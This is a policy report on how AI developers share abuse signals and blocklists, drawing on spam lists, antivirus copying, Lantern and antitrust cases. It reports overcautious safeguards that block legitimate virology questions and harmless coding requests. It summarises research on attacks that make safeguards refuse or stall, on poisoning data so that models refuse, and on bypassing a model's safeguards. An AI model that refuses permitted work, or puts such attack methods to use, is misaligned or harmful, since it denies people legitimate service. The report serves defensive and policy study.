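Even an accurate report about one attack can affect innocent users. In a case that didn't involve a blocklist entry, Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the work involved as routine defensive security, and less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which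 affects programmers who never tried the technique.

In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. After the update, Fable 5 was expected to answer most people's everyday health questions, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

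Such comparisons depend on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic uses the term for a block that the classifier was not supposed to make. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it has done what Anthropic intended, so the block is not a false positive, however legitimate the research is. A company can therefore report a very low false-positive rate while refusing most of the honest requests in a field.

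When Anthropic's own apps switch a Fable 5 user to another model, they show a notice, label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and let the user report a mistake. Blocks based on a shared entry would be easier to correct if they were equally visible.

### A safe harbour for research

Some researchers want AI companies to promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers feared losing their accounts, and that this had happened at many companies. The speaker proposed that companies voluntarily commit to protecting clearly defined good-faith research.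 Companies already give some researchers explicit permission, but the speaker objected that this lets companies choose the researchers and makes the field less representative.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard framework for authorising such tests and protecting researchers legally. CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on earlier efforts, including the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law.

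These proposals deal mainly with permission and legal risk. A company that has promised not to sue researchers could still close a researcher's account automatically because of a shared entry. To prevent that, it would have to check for good-faith research before acting on a match and before contributing an entry of its own. Someone would have to do this checking, since an abuser can claim to be a researcher. The promise would also bind only the companies that made it.

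### Causing refusals on purpose

Most research on attacking safeguards concerns harmful requests that get through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an attacker could also make a safeguard refuse harmless requests. This is a denial-of-service attack because it keeps people from using a service.

Adding a harmless-looking string of about 30 characters to users' requests made Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safeguard model, refuse more than 97 percent of them. The requests covered general questions, programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. The researchers assumed that the attacker could already insert text into the victim's requests, for instance by compromising the victim's software. That access is hard to get, and an attacker who has it may have simpler ways to cause trouble, though an unexplained refusal is harder to trace than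 a crash.

The study tested Llama Guard, Vicuna and ChatGPT models from several generations ago, so its percentages don't describe current safeguards. Switching to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, would make the attack less harmful because many victims would still get an answer. But the weaker model's own safeguards may also block the request.

Safeguards can also deny service by making users wait, without misclassifying anything. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studied guardrails that use a language model to check what an AI agent is doing. Attackers who could place text in material that the agent read were able to trap the guardrail in very long reasoning, which increased delays in complete systems by up to 148 times.

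One malicious document could also slow down other agents that relied on the same guardrail. Operators would then have to either let actions through when a check takes too long, which disables the safeguard, or stop everything, which shuts out innocent users. A shared blocklist creates a similar dependence on one source, but an attacker who poisoned it would not need access to each victim's requests or documents.

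### When a model learns from a false entry

Deleting a false entry may not undo its effects on AI models, because the Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information in safeguards and fine-tuning data.

Suppose a contributor mistakes an ordinary toxicology question for a jailbreak. A recipient generates 200 variations of it, pairs each with a refusal, and trains its model on them. The contributor later withdraws the entry, and the recipient deletes it from its blocklist. The model will still tend to refuse toxicologists' questions, because training has changed its weights and no single weight corresponds to the entry. To undo the mistake, the recipient has to know which training examples came from the entry, then retrain without them or train the model further on better ones. The recipient may not realise that anything needs correcting, since the refusals look like ordinary caution.

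A few poisoned examples can have a large effect under the right conditions. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Zhang, Xiong and Mao reported that fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 examples that paired harmless requests with refusals made it refuse 78 percent of users' prompts.

The experiment differs from the Forum's exchange in several ways, most of which make the experiment look more alarming. The attacker could choose the fine-tuning data, whereas a contributor to a shared list would not control what a recipient did with an entry. A careful developer would mix the resulting examples with many others, including harmless requests that the model should answer, and would probably notice before release if the model refused most prompts. But a false entry could still do harm by making the model refuse questions about one narrow subject, which a general test could easily miss. Synthetic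 data could also turn one entry into far more than 20 examples.

Anthropic's biology update shows how much work it takes to correct a trained safeguard, even when the company knows exactly what is wrong. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous requests. The update came about two months after Fable 5's launch. The excessive blocking was Anthropic's own choice, not the result of poisoning, but a company that had trained a classifier on a false entry might have to go through much the same process, after first finding the source of the problem.

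### Lantern and the sharing of account signals

The closest precedent for sharing information about accounts is Lantern, through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023. Twenty-eight technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled by the end of 2025, according to the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

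When a Lantern participant finds abuse on its own service, it reviews the case manually and uploads signals that may help others find related activity, with at least one label from a common taxonomy. The signals go into ThreatExchange, a platform developed by Meta, where other participants can look them up. Lantern has no automatic enforcement, and participants must investigate and find a violation of their own rules before they act. In 2025, 22 participants used Lantern through a user interface, and only five connected their own software to exchange data with it. The Tech Coalition wants more participants to connect their software, which would save work but also make it easier to process signals without much thought.

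| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 | Deleted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 609 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 453 |
| Total | 983,602 | 44,210 |

Account information made up only 0.7 percent of the signals shared in 2025, yet participants reported action against about 31,500 accounts that year, beyond any action the original contributors took. One reason is that a single tip can uncover a network. Signals from Meta led the payments company Block to 18 Cash App accounts connected with suspected sales of abuse material, which Block would have struggled to detect on its own. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. This is a strong argument for sharing, but a wrong signal could also lead investigators to several innocent people, and because financial institutions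 take part, someone might lose access to their money by mistake.

Companies rely most on account information when there is no illegal image to identify. It made up 96 percent of the signals about grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse them. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that grooming has no standard definition, and that people have accused LGBTQ users of it for discussing sexual orientation or gender identity. A company that receives a grooming signal may have to rely on another company's interpretation of a conversation it can't see, whereas it can recognise an abuse image when it finds a copy.

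BSR was also concerned that if one company uploaded every exchange containing a certain keyword, the others could not tell what people had meant by it. Some participants told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to verify or trust them. BSR found that most participants checked signals manually, but warned that others might act on them automatically. A company might do this because it has few moderators or fears legal penalties for missing abuse.

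The Tech Coalition commissioned the assessment, and BSR carried it out between April and August 2023, when only ten companies were taking part. The assessment identifies what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. Since then, the Tech Coalition has introduced annual training and compliance reviews, which 30 of the 31 participants completed in 2025, while the other had joined too late in the year.

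It has also restricted signals about minors who appear to be the main offenders. A contributor must take extra care to verify these signals and show that sharing them is necessary, and the Tech Coalition helps the contributor send them only to the company directly concerned. AI developers could do the same with accounts they suspect on weak evidence, since a company can seek a second opinion without telling all its competitors.

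Lantern's data is less informative about prompts. The Tech Coalition counts them together with keywords, so the number of prompts is unknown. In 2025 participants shared 5,641 signals labelled as AI-related, up from 327 the year before, but all were web addresses from social media companies. Most led to services that use AI to create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products in 2026 and set up a group to work out how they should share and use signals.

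Readers also cannot tell from the deletions how often contributors were wrong, because participants delete signals when the permitted storage period ends as well as when a signal breaks the programme's rules. Some of the signals they deleted in 2025 may date from earlier years. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each deleted signal and the date of its removal. The 2025 report gives neither of the error counts that BSR had suggested publishing.

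## How one wrong entry spreads across companies

Lantern's participants have to investigate a signal before they act on it. If companies skip that step, one wrong entry can lock a person out of many services. The error spreads when companies automatically block entries on the same list, when they copy one another's verdicts, and when someone treats a listing as grounds for a harsher penalty.

### Automatic use of a common list

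Automatic blocking is common in email. Li and colleagues looked for the names of blocklists in 190 million bounce notices that Coremail had received over 15 months. They found 307,244 recipient domains that used one, including 53 of the 100 that received the most mail. All 53 used Spamhaus. The true numbers are probably higher, because some servers don't name the list when they reject a message.

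About 95 percent of the domains that used blocklists relied on only one, so they had no second list to compare it with. Many may not have chosen the list themselves. Microsoft's Outlook.com handled mail for about 60 percent of these domains, and a single decision at a company like that can affect thousands of organisations.

Li and colleagues also opened accounts with 15 popular email providers and sent them mail from a server on Spamhaus's list. Seven providers rejected more than 99 percent of the messages, although all 15 had accepted mail from the server before the listing. The other eight presumably either don't use the list or treat a match as only one sign of spam.

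### Copying another company's verdict

An error can also spread without a common list. Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and can see one another's verdicts on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many companies' scanners. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky set out to show that its competitors were copying these verdicts. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the company created 20 harmless files, deliberately flagged ten of them as malicious, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were also flagging the ten mislabelled files.

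A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same thing with one file. Kaspersky added a false detection for the file at the magazine's request, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers used far more files than they could check, so they classified many by what other scanners reported. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file could therefore lose marks for missing a threat. AI developers might feel similar pressure if the press criticised them for serving a user whom a competitor had banned.

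ESET, a rival antivirus company, objected in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had detected only one or two of the files, and that one had merely called them "suspicious". Kaspersky acknowledged that some scanners may also have flagged the files because their own detection rules misfired. Results for the ten files without false detections could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky's post doesn't include them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of copying, but not of its extent. Researchers from both companies later agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that errors can pass from one vendor to another.

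A cascade of false detections can start without anyone lying. Boris Sharov, the head of the antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of the products did. Sharov was recalling an experiment from over three years earlier, and he had a commercial interest in criticising vendors that copy detections. A commenter on a Panda Security blog post (2010) remembered a similar case from working at ESET. Kaspersky had mistaken a harmless program for a worm, other vendors followed within two days, and people complained that ESET didn't detect it.

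Antivirus companies have sensible reasons to rely on each other's work. ESET pointed out that antivirus laboratories received tens of thousands of samples a day and had to automate as much as possible. But a copied verdict looks the same as an original one, so someone who sees 14 companies agree may not realise that only one of them examined the file.

In August 2015, Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky had gone much further than its experiment. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two anonymous former employees said the company had secretly tricked Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals into flagging harmless files, off and on for more than ten years. They said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

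Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) complained that Reuters had published them without evidence. He said his own company had been a victim in 2012, when its products flagged genuine files from the gaming service Steam and two other companies.

Somebody attacked the antivirus industry in this way. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program disabled legitimate printer software because it resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious. Microsoft's researchers eventually found thousands of doctored files. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and antivirus companies met privately later that year but did not identify the culprit.

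According to iTnews, by 2015 security executives considered false detections much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. This made copying safer, and companies continued to exchange samples.

### When a listing leads to a harsher penalty

Some organisations use spam blocklists to impose much harsher penalties than refusing mail. Domain registries, the companies that run endings such as .xyz and .online, can take a domain offline, including its website and email.

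Li and colleagues followed 219,961 new domains for a month in 2024 to see how registries responded to blocklist entries. Blocklists included 7,019 of the domains, and 398 of those went offline in a way that strongly suggests the registry had removed them. Among domain endings with at least 20 listed domains, there were 11 where registries removed more than half of the listed domains, including four where they removed all of them. For the other endings, they removed fewer than 10 percent. The 11 endings belong to four registries, which run 51 endings in total. One of the four, Radix, typically acted about a day after a domain was listed.

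Many of these domains were probably abusive, and the registries may have had their own evidence against some of them. But some registries say they use lists from Spamhaus or Surbl, both of which listed the researchers' forged domains. Someone could therefore lose a website because of email they never sent, though the researchers did not test whether a registry would remove a domain listed this way.

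An entry may be reliable enough for one purpose but not for another. If a mail server wrongly refuses a message, the sender can try to reach the recipient some other way, but a business whose domain disappears may lose all its customers. An AI developer might share a weak suspicion so that others can watch an account, and a cloud provider might then shut down the customer's servers because of it.

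One listing can also make another harder to remove. Some blocklist providers delay removal for senders they have listed before, or refuse to remove them early. Another provider, Justspam, won't remove a sender on request while any of 14 other popular lists still includes it. If two providers had this rule and each checked the other's list, a sender on both could not get off either one by asking.

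### How often every company blocks the same person

Suppose five AI developers each wrongly block 0.1 percent of their innocent users. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five block a given innocent user is 0.001^5, or one in 10^15. If all five instead block everyone on a shared list that wrongly includes 0.1 percent of innocent users, one innocent user in 1,000 loses all five services. Each company still has an error rate of 0.1 percent, so none of them would notice the difference in its own figures.

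Reality lies between these extremes. Even if companies share nothing, their errors are not independent, because some people's ordinary work looks more like abuse than other people's. If *q* is a particular user's chance of a wrong block at each company, and the companies otherwise decide independently, then

share of users blocked by all *k* companies = average of *q*^*k* over all users

The average depends mostly on the few users with a high *q*. In the two middle rows of the table, no one outside the at-risk group can be wrongly blocked, so each company's overall error rate is still 0.1 percent.

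| How the five companies decide | Innocent users blocked by all five |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same risk for everyone | 1 in 10^15 |
| Independently, but 1% of users have a 10% risk at each company | 1 in 10 million |
| Independently, but 0.2% of users have a 50% risk at each company | 1 in 16,000 |
| All obey the same list | 1 in 1,000 |

A shared list may do less harm than the last row suggests, because some companies may review matches before acting. Also, a false entry for an email address won't affect an account that the same person opened with a different address.

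Research on other kinds of AI systems has found strongly correlated errors across companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems misunderstood 1.9, 2.5 and 8.1 percent of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 0.004 percent of the recordings. In fact, all three failed on about 1 percent, roughly half the error rate of the best system.

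Improving one system did little to help people whom all the systems had failed. On average, only 10 percent of a system's improvements were on items the other two had also got wrong, although these made up 27 percent of the items it could have improved on. Similarly, better safeguards at one AI company might mostly help users who could already have gone to another company.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

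Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so these were not necessarily all errors. Neither study tested safeguard classifiers, but both give reason to doubt that five developers' classifiers would fail independently.

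Shared training data can make the problem worse. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. If several members of the Frontier Model Forum train classifiers on the jailbreaks they exchanged, they may refuse the same harmless requests even without a common blocklist.

Some researchers think the dangers of using one algorithm everywhere are exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if three people apply for two jobs, one will not get a job, however the employers rank them, so using the same algorithm may change who is excluded but not how many people are.

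This argument doesn't apply well to access to AI services, because blocking one user doesn't free a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when everyone above a fixed score gets a job, people have a better chance if employers use different algorithms. They also argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and correct. A shared blocklist could have the same advantage, since deleting one false entry might restore access everywhere if no recipient had kept its own copy.

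### What sharing prevents

Abusers also benefit when companies make these decisions independently. If five companies each independently have an 80 percent chance of catching an abuser, the abuser has about a 67 percent chance of keeping at least one account, which may be all a serious abuser needs.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. A shared warning might have helped another company recognise the user. But the wider operation also used AI models that it ran itself, which a blocklist shared among companies can't stop anyone from using.

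Information from one company can be useful to another. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed public reporting had allowed it to link an influence operation Anthropic exposed to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had disrupted. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An investigator would want to know that, even if it didn't show what the person was doing on ChatGPT.

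### Using an entry without spreading its errors

A company can keep much of this benefit by treating an entry as a reason to review an account and banning the user only if its own records show abuse. OpenAI says much of the threat activity it sees involves requests that could be innocent, such as translating text or modifying code, so it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. A reviewer can do the same when an account matches an entry.

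Suppose all five companies review their matches, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly confirming a false entry. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a wrongly listed user has a 41 percent chance of losing at least one service, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. With automatic bans, the user would always lose all five. The benefit of review would be smaller if every reviewer saw the same misleading evidence or assumed that the contributor must be right.

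A real abuser can keep working during a review. For dangerous requests, a company could temporarily restrict only the relevant capability, such as help with hacking. It could also treat a match as one factor among several and restrict the account only if it already looks suspicious. Li and colleagues similarly advise email providers and registries to consult several sources instead of relying on one blocklist.

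Contributors can also share a description of an abuser's methods instead of a verdict on an account. Anthropic said it hoped its September 2026 report would help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. A developer that uses the report this way has to find its own evidence before it bans anyone. This approach misses abusers who change their methods, but one company's mistake about a person is less likely to get that person banned by another.

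If a company does copy a verdict, it should record where the verdict came from and whether anyone has checked it since, so that others don't mistake the copy for an independent judgment. Anyone considering a harsher penalty needs evidence strong enough to justify it. A registry could ask a domain's owner for an explanation before taking the domain offline, although some fraudulent websites would then stay up for a few more days.

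## Use of shared lists against competitors, critics and users

Some people would benefit if an innocent person or company ended up on a shared list. A shop might gain customers if a rival lost its website, and a government might want to silence a critic. Their options depend on their access. An outsider has to mislead a contributor or the list's operator. A member, which the other members already trust, can submit an entry itself. A government can press members to add entries or force them to by law.

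Other blocking systems have been used, or allegedly used, against competitors, critics and users. No public case involves information that AI developers share with one another, so the comparisons with AI are partly conjecture.

### Outsiders and false copyright notices

The best-documented abuse by outsiders involves copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can send an online service a notice asking it to remove infringing material. If the service removes the material quickly and meets some other conditions, it isn't liable for what its users posted. It risks losing this protection if it ignores a notice that contains all the required elements, even though it usually can't tell who owns the copyright.

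Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in a federal court in California, accused two men in Vietnam of using this procedure against competing online shops. According to Google, they created at least 65 accounts and sent thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web pages, many of which sold printed T-shirts. Google suspected that their notices against more than half a million other pages were also false.

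Many of the notices were crude. The senders claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, and sometimes gave their company's name as "TESTTT". They had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had the right to complain, which does little to deter someone using a false name. Google nevertheless temporarily removed a significant number of the pages, because a false notice with all the required elements often has the same effect as a genuine one.

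The men did the most harm to one of Google's advertising customers, targeting more than 35,000 of its pages between August and December 2022. Its traffic fell sharply during the holiday season, and the customer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before Google restored all the pages. Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

Google receives notices against more than 600 million web addresses a year. The men targeted 117,000 pages over several years, which is about 0.02 percent of one year's total. Google's overall error rate could therefore have been very low even though one business lost millions.

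In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), permanently barred the defendants from sending false notices and from creating Google accounts. They never appeared in court, so Google won by default and nobody challenged its evidence. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that Google did not ask for money. The order may be hard to enforce against people abroad who have already used dozens of accounts and false names.

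AI developers are less exposed to this kind of abuse in two respects. They do not lose legal protection if they take a week to check a shared item. Also, only members can submit information to the Frontier Model Forum, whereas anyone can send Google a copyright notice. An outsider would have to mislead a member, for example with a false abuse report, or induce suspicious behaviour, as in the HADES experiment with mail servers. But if that worked, the member would submit the entry in good faith, and the recipients would see only that a trusted company had vouched for it.

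### Members that label a competitor's product

A member with a grudge can misuse a shared list without a false identity. Former employees made a similar allegation against Kaspersky, saying the antivirus company had tricked its rivals into flagging harmless files, which Kaspersky denied. A long lawsuit between two other security companies is more informative about the law, although it concerns one company's own blocklist rather than a shared one.

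Enigma Software and Malwarebytes both sell programs that remove malware. Bloomberg Law's *Enigma Suit Over Malwarebytes Blocking Programs Revived Again* (2023) reports Enigma's allegation that Malwarebytes began flagging its products in 2016. Malwarebytes called them "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Hueston Hennigan, the law firm that later took over Malwarebytes' defence, says Enigma sued in New York and the case then moved to California.

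| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Federal district court in California | Dismissed the case because Malwarebytes had legal immunity |
| 2019 | Court of appeals (Ninth Circuit) | Revived the case |
| 2020 | Supreme Court | Refused to hear Malwarebytes' appeal |
| 2021 | Federal district court | Dismissed the case again because the labels were opinions |
| 2023 | Court of appeals (Ninth Circuit) | Revived most of the case |

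The immunity came from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that provide tools for blocking objectionable material. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that this protection does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's product to harm competition. The court did not decide whether Malwarebytes had done so. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, so an AI developer there can't assume that describing a block as a security measure will end a competitor's lawsuit early.

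In the 2023 decision, the judges held that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company uses them about software, so a competitor can sue for false advertising if they are untrue (Tushnet, 2023, *The fact/opinion divide*). They considered "potentially unwanted program" an opinion. One judge dissented, warning of a "chilling message to cybersecurity companies" that classify programs as malware (quoted in Winston & Strawn, 2023).

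Goldman criticised the decision more strongly in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* and saw no way for Enigma to win in the end. He noted that the court had not decided whether a threat label is the kind of commercial speech that false advertising law covers. The parties were still disputing the labels in 2024. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, reports Malwarebytes' argument that it had disclosed its definitions of "threat" and "malicious", so a reasonable customer would not conclude that Enigma's software was malware.

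In these rulings, the courts decided only whether Enigma could continue with its claims, not whether the labels were false or Malwarebytes had acted in bad faith. A company may also have an honest reason to flag a competitor's program, since some programs sold as security tools mislead their buyers.

The 2023 decision gives contributors who worry about lawsuits a reason to use vague labels in a shared blocklist. Calling an account a "distiller" is a claim that could be proved or disproved, while calling its traffic "unwanted" is closer to an opinion. The vaguer label is also less useful to a recipient trying to check the entry. The false advertising claim might also fail for a confidential entry, because a message to five other companies would be hard to call an advertisement. The listed company would then need another claim, such as defamation, and would first have to find out that the entry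 existed.

### An accusation against the terrorist-content database

At least one lawsuit has accused a member of using a shared hash database against a competitor's business partners. In *Dangaard v. Instagram, LLC et al* (2022), adult performers alleged that Meta had favoured the subscription site OnlyFans by suppressing performers who promoted rival sites. They claimed that Meta had classified those performers as dangerous individuals or organisations and submitted their material to the shared database of terrorist content, which Meta managed at the time.

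The performers' evidence was mainly a sudden fall in their social media traffic. They argued that the fall was so large that "only automated processes could be responsible", according to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers*. Automated processes may have been responsible, but platforms have many of them, and a change to Instagram's ordinary rules on sexual content could have had the same effect. Meta said it had investigated and found no evidence that anyone had abused the database. In the complaint, the performers objected that Meta did not explain how it had investigated.

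In September 2024 Judge William Alsup ruled for Meta. He wrote that the performers had "ample opportunity" to look for proof and "failed to find any", but criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" of its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024) also reports that he admonished the company in the decision.

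The case is therefore not evidence that a member misused the database, but it shows how hard such an accusation is to test. A mail sender can look up an IP address on a public spam blocklist, but these performers couldn't look up their own pictures. After two and a half years of litigation, they still had no record that showed whether the accusation was true. If it was false, complete records would have helped Meta too.

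### When sharing becomes a boycott

A company can usually refuse a customer for its own reasons, but competitors that agree to refuse the same customer can violate competition law. Lawyers call this a group boycott or a concerted refusal to deal. US courts treat a boycott as illegal almost automatically if companies with market power cut off a competitor from something it needs, without any plausible benefit to competition. In most other cases, the courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

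Companies can warn one another about dishonest customers without engaging in a boycott. In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about overdue debts and about contractors who might be ordering cement under false pretences. The manufacturers had not agreed on how to use the information, and each made its own decisions.

By the same reasoning, AI developers face the least legal risk if each investigates a shared item and decides for itself. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement promised to ban everyone on a list, they would be much closer to a boycott. Automatic blocking falls somewhere in between, because a start-up that lost access to every leading model on the same afternoon could argue that the companies had agreed in practice, even if they had never promised each other anything. Independent review also reduces the number of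 users the companies wrongly block.

The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 update that its legal and technical arrangements supported confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and "ensuring antitrust compliance", but it did not explain how. Its published terms allow members to use shared information only for safety and security, so a member that used it to take a rival's customers would break the agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks for this.

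In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were thinking of technical details such as malware signatures, which reveal little about a company's prices or plans. A list of heavy customers suspected of building a competing product is much more commercially sensitive.

Anthropic asked the Senate Banking Committee in a letter for clearer antitrust rules so that AI companies could share threat intelligence, The Rundown AI reports. The request has become part of a larger argument about whether competitors may jointly slow AI development. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson is sceptical of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.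 The Trump administration has dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit by people who believe the companies have already coordinated a slowdown. The suit does not concern shared lists, but it shows that customers are willing to sue over cooperation in the name of safety.

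The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to exchange warnings. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented a similar position to its contributors as one of two options. Clear guidance on what companies may share would make honest exchange easier. A broad exemption could also remove one of the few legal remedies for companies whose competitors list them unfairly.

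### The dispute over distillation

These problems are worst for distillation, where the suspected abuser is often a competitor. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered the campaigns they had detected a breach of their terms of service because the aim was to train directly competing models. Blocking a distiller may gain a company market share even if its concern about safety is sincere, whereas blocking someone trying to make a nerve agent does not.

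The developers argue that copying a model spreads its abilities without its restrictions. Anthropic and other US companies build safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and Anthropic believes a model built through illicit distillation is unlikely to retain them. Foreign laboratories could then supply the unprotected capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

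Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of an OpenAI report, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a model on a stronger model's full reasoning and another copy on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copy trained on full reasoning generally scored much higher on cybersecurity tests. Distillation can therefore transfer a dangerous skill, but the experiment, as 新智元 describes it, did not measure whether the copies refused harmful requests.

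Much of what distillers take also has commercial value. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in their September advisory and listed what DeepSeek had allegedly extracted, including legal specialisation, creative writing and question answering. These aren't weapons skills, although the list also included the ability to act as an agent, which can help with hacking. The agencies described the campaigns as "threatening U.S. technological leadership", which is a concern about competition between countries as well as safety.

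Critics emphasise this commercial side. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the companies' cooperation as a way to protect their commercial edge from Chinese rivals that undercut their prices. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the response to distillation as a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. The university has its own national perspective, and the developers have a financial interest in their own account.

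Both sides can be right, since a measure that keeps dangerous abilities from spreading can also protect a company's profits. For a shared list, it matters more whether the entries are accurate and whether the companies would act on the same evidence against someone who wasn't a competitor.

### Ordinary users and researchers

Critics also fear that measures against distillation will affect people who are not copying anything. Reports from November 2026 give some reason for concern, though they involve OpenAI's own decisions rather than a shared list.

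On 8 November many ChatGPT users complained that they had suddenly lost their accounts. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that they included subscribers paying $200 a month, some of whom said they had received no warning. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) found that complaints were concentrated among people who had resold access or shared accounts, but some came from people with student accounts and people who said they had only used the service themselves. One group of accounts had been bought in countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and the Philippines.

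These complaints were posted on social media, and people who broke the rules may not admit it, so the complaints can't be used to count how many innocent users lost access. OpenAI had not explained the bans when 机器之心 published its article, which treated a crackdown on resale and distillation as one of several plausible causes.

Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it was banning whole networks of accounts suspected of distillation, sometimes tens of thousands in a week. 新智元 warned that if OpenAI identified one account in a network, it would ban the connected accounts too. Banning whole networks makes sense against an organised campaign that can replace a single account within minutes, but the connections have to be reliable. A student who shared a payment card or bought access from the wrong reseller might look like part of the network, and the mistake would spread if OpenAI shared the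 full list of accounts with other companies.

机器之心 also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher reverse-engineered software. Eleven days later OpenAI apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. OpenAI could correct this mistake itself because it had made the decision.

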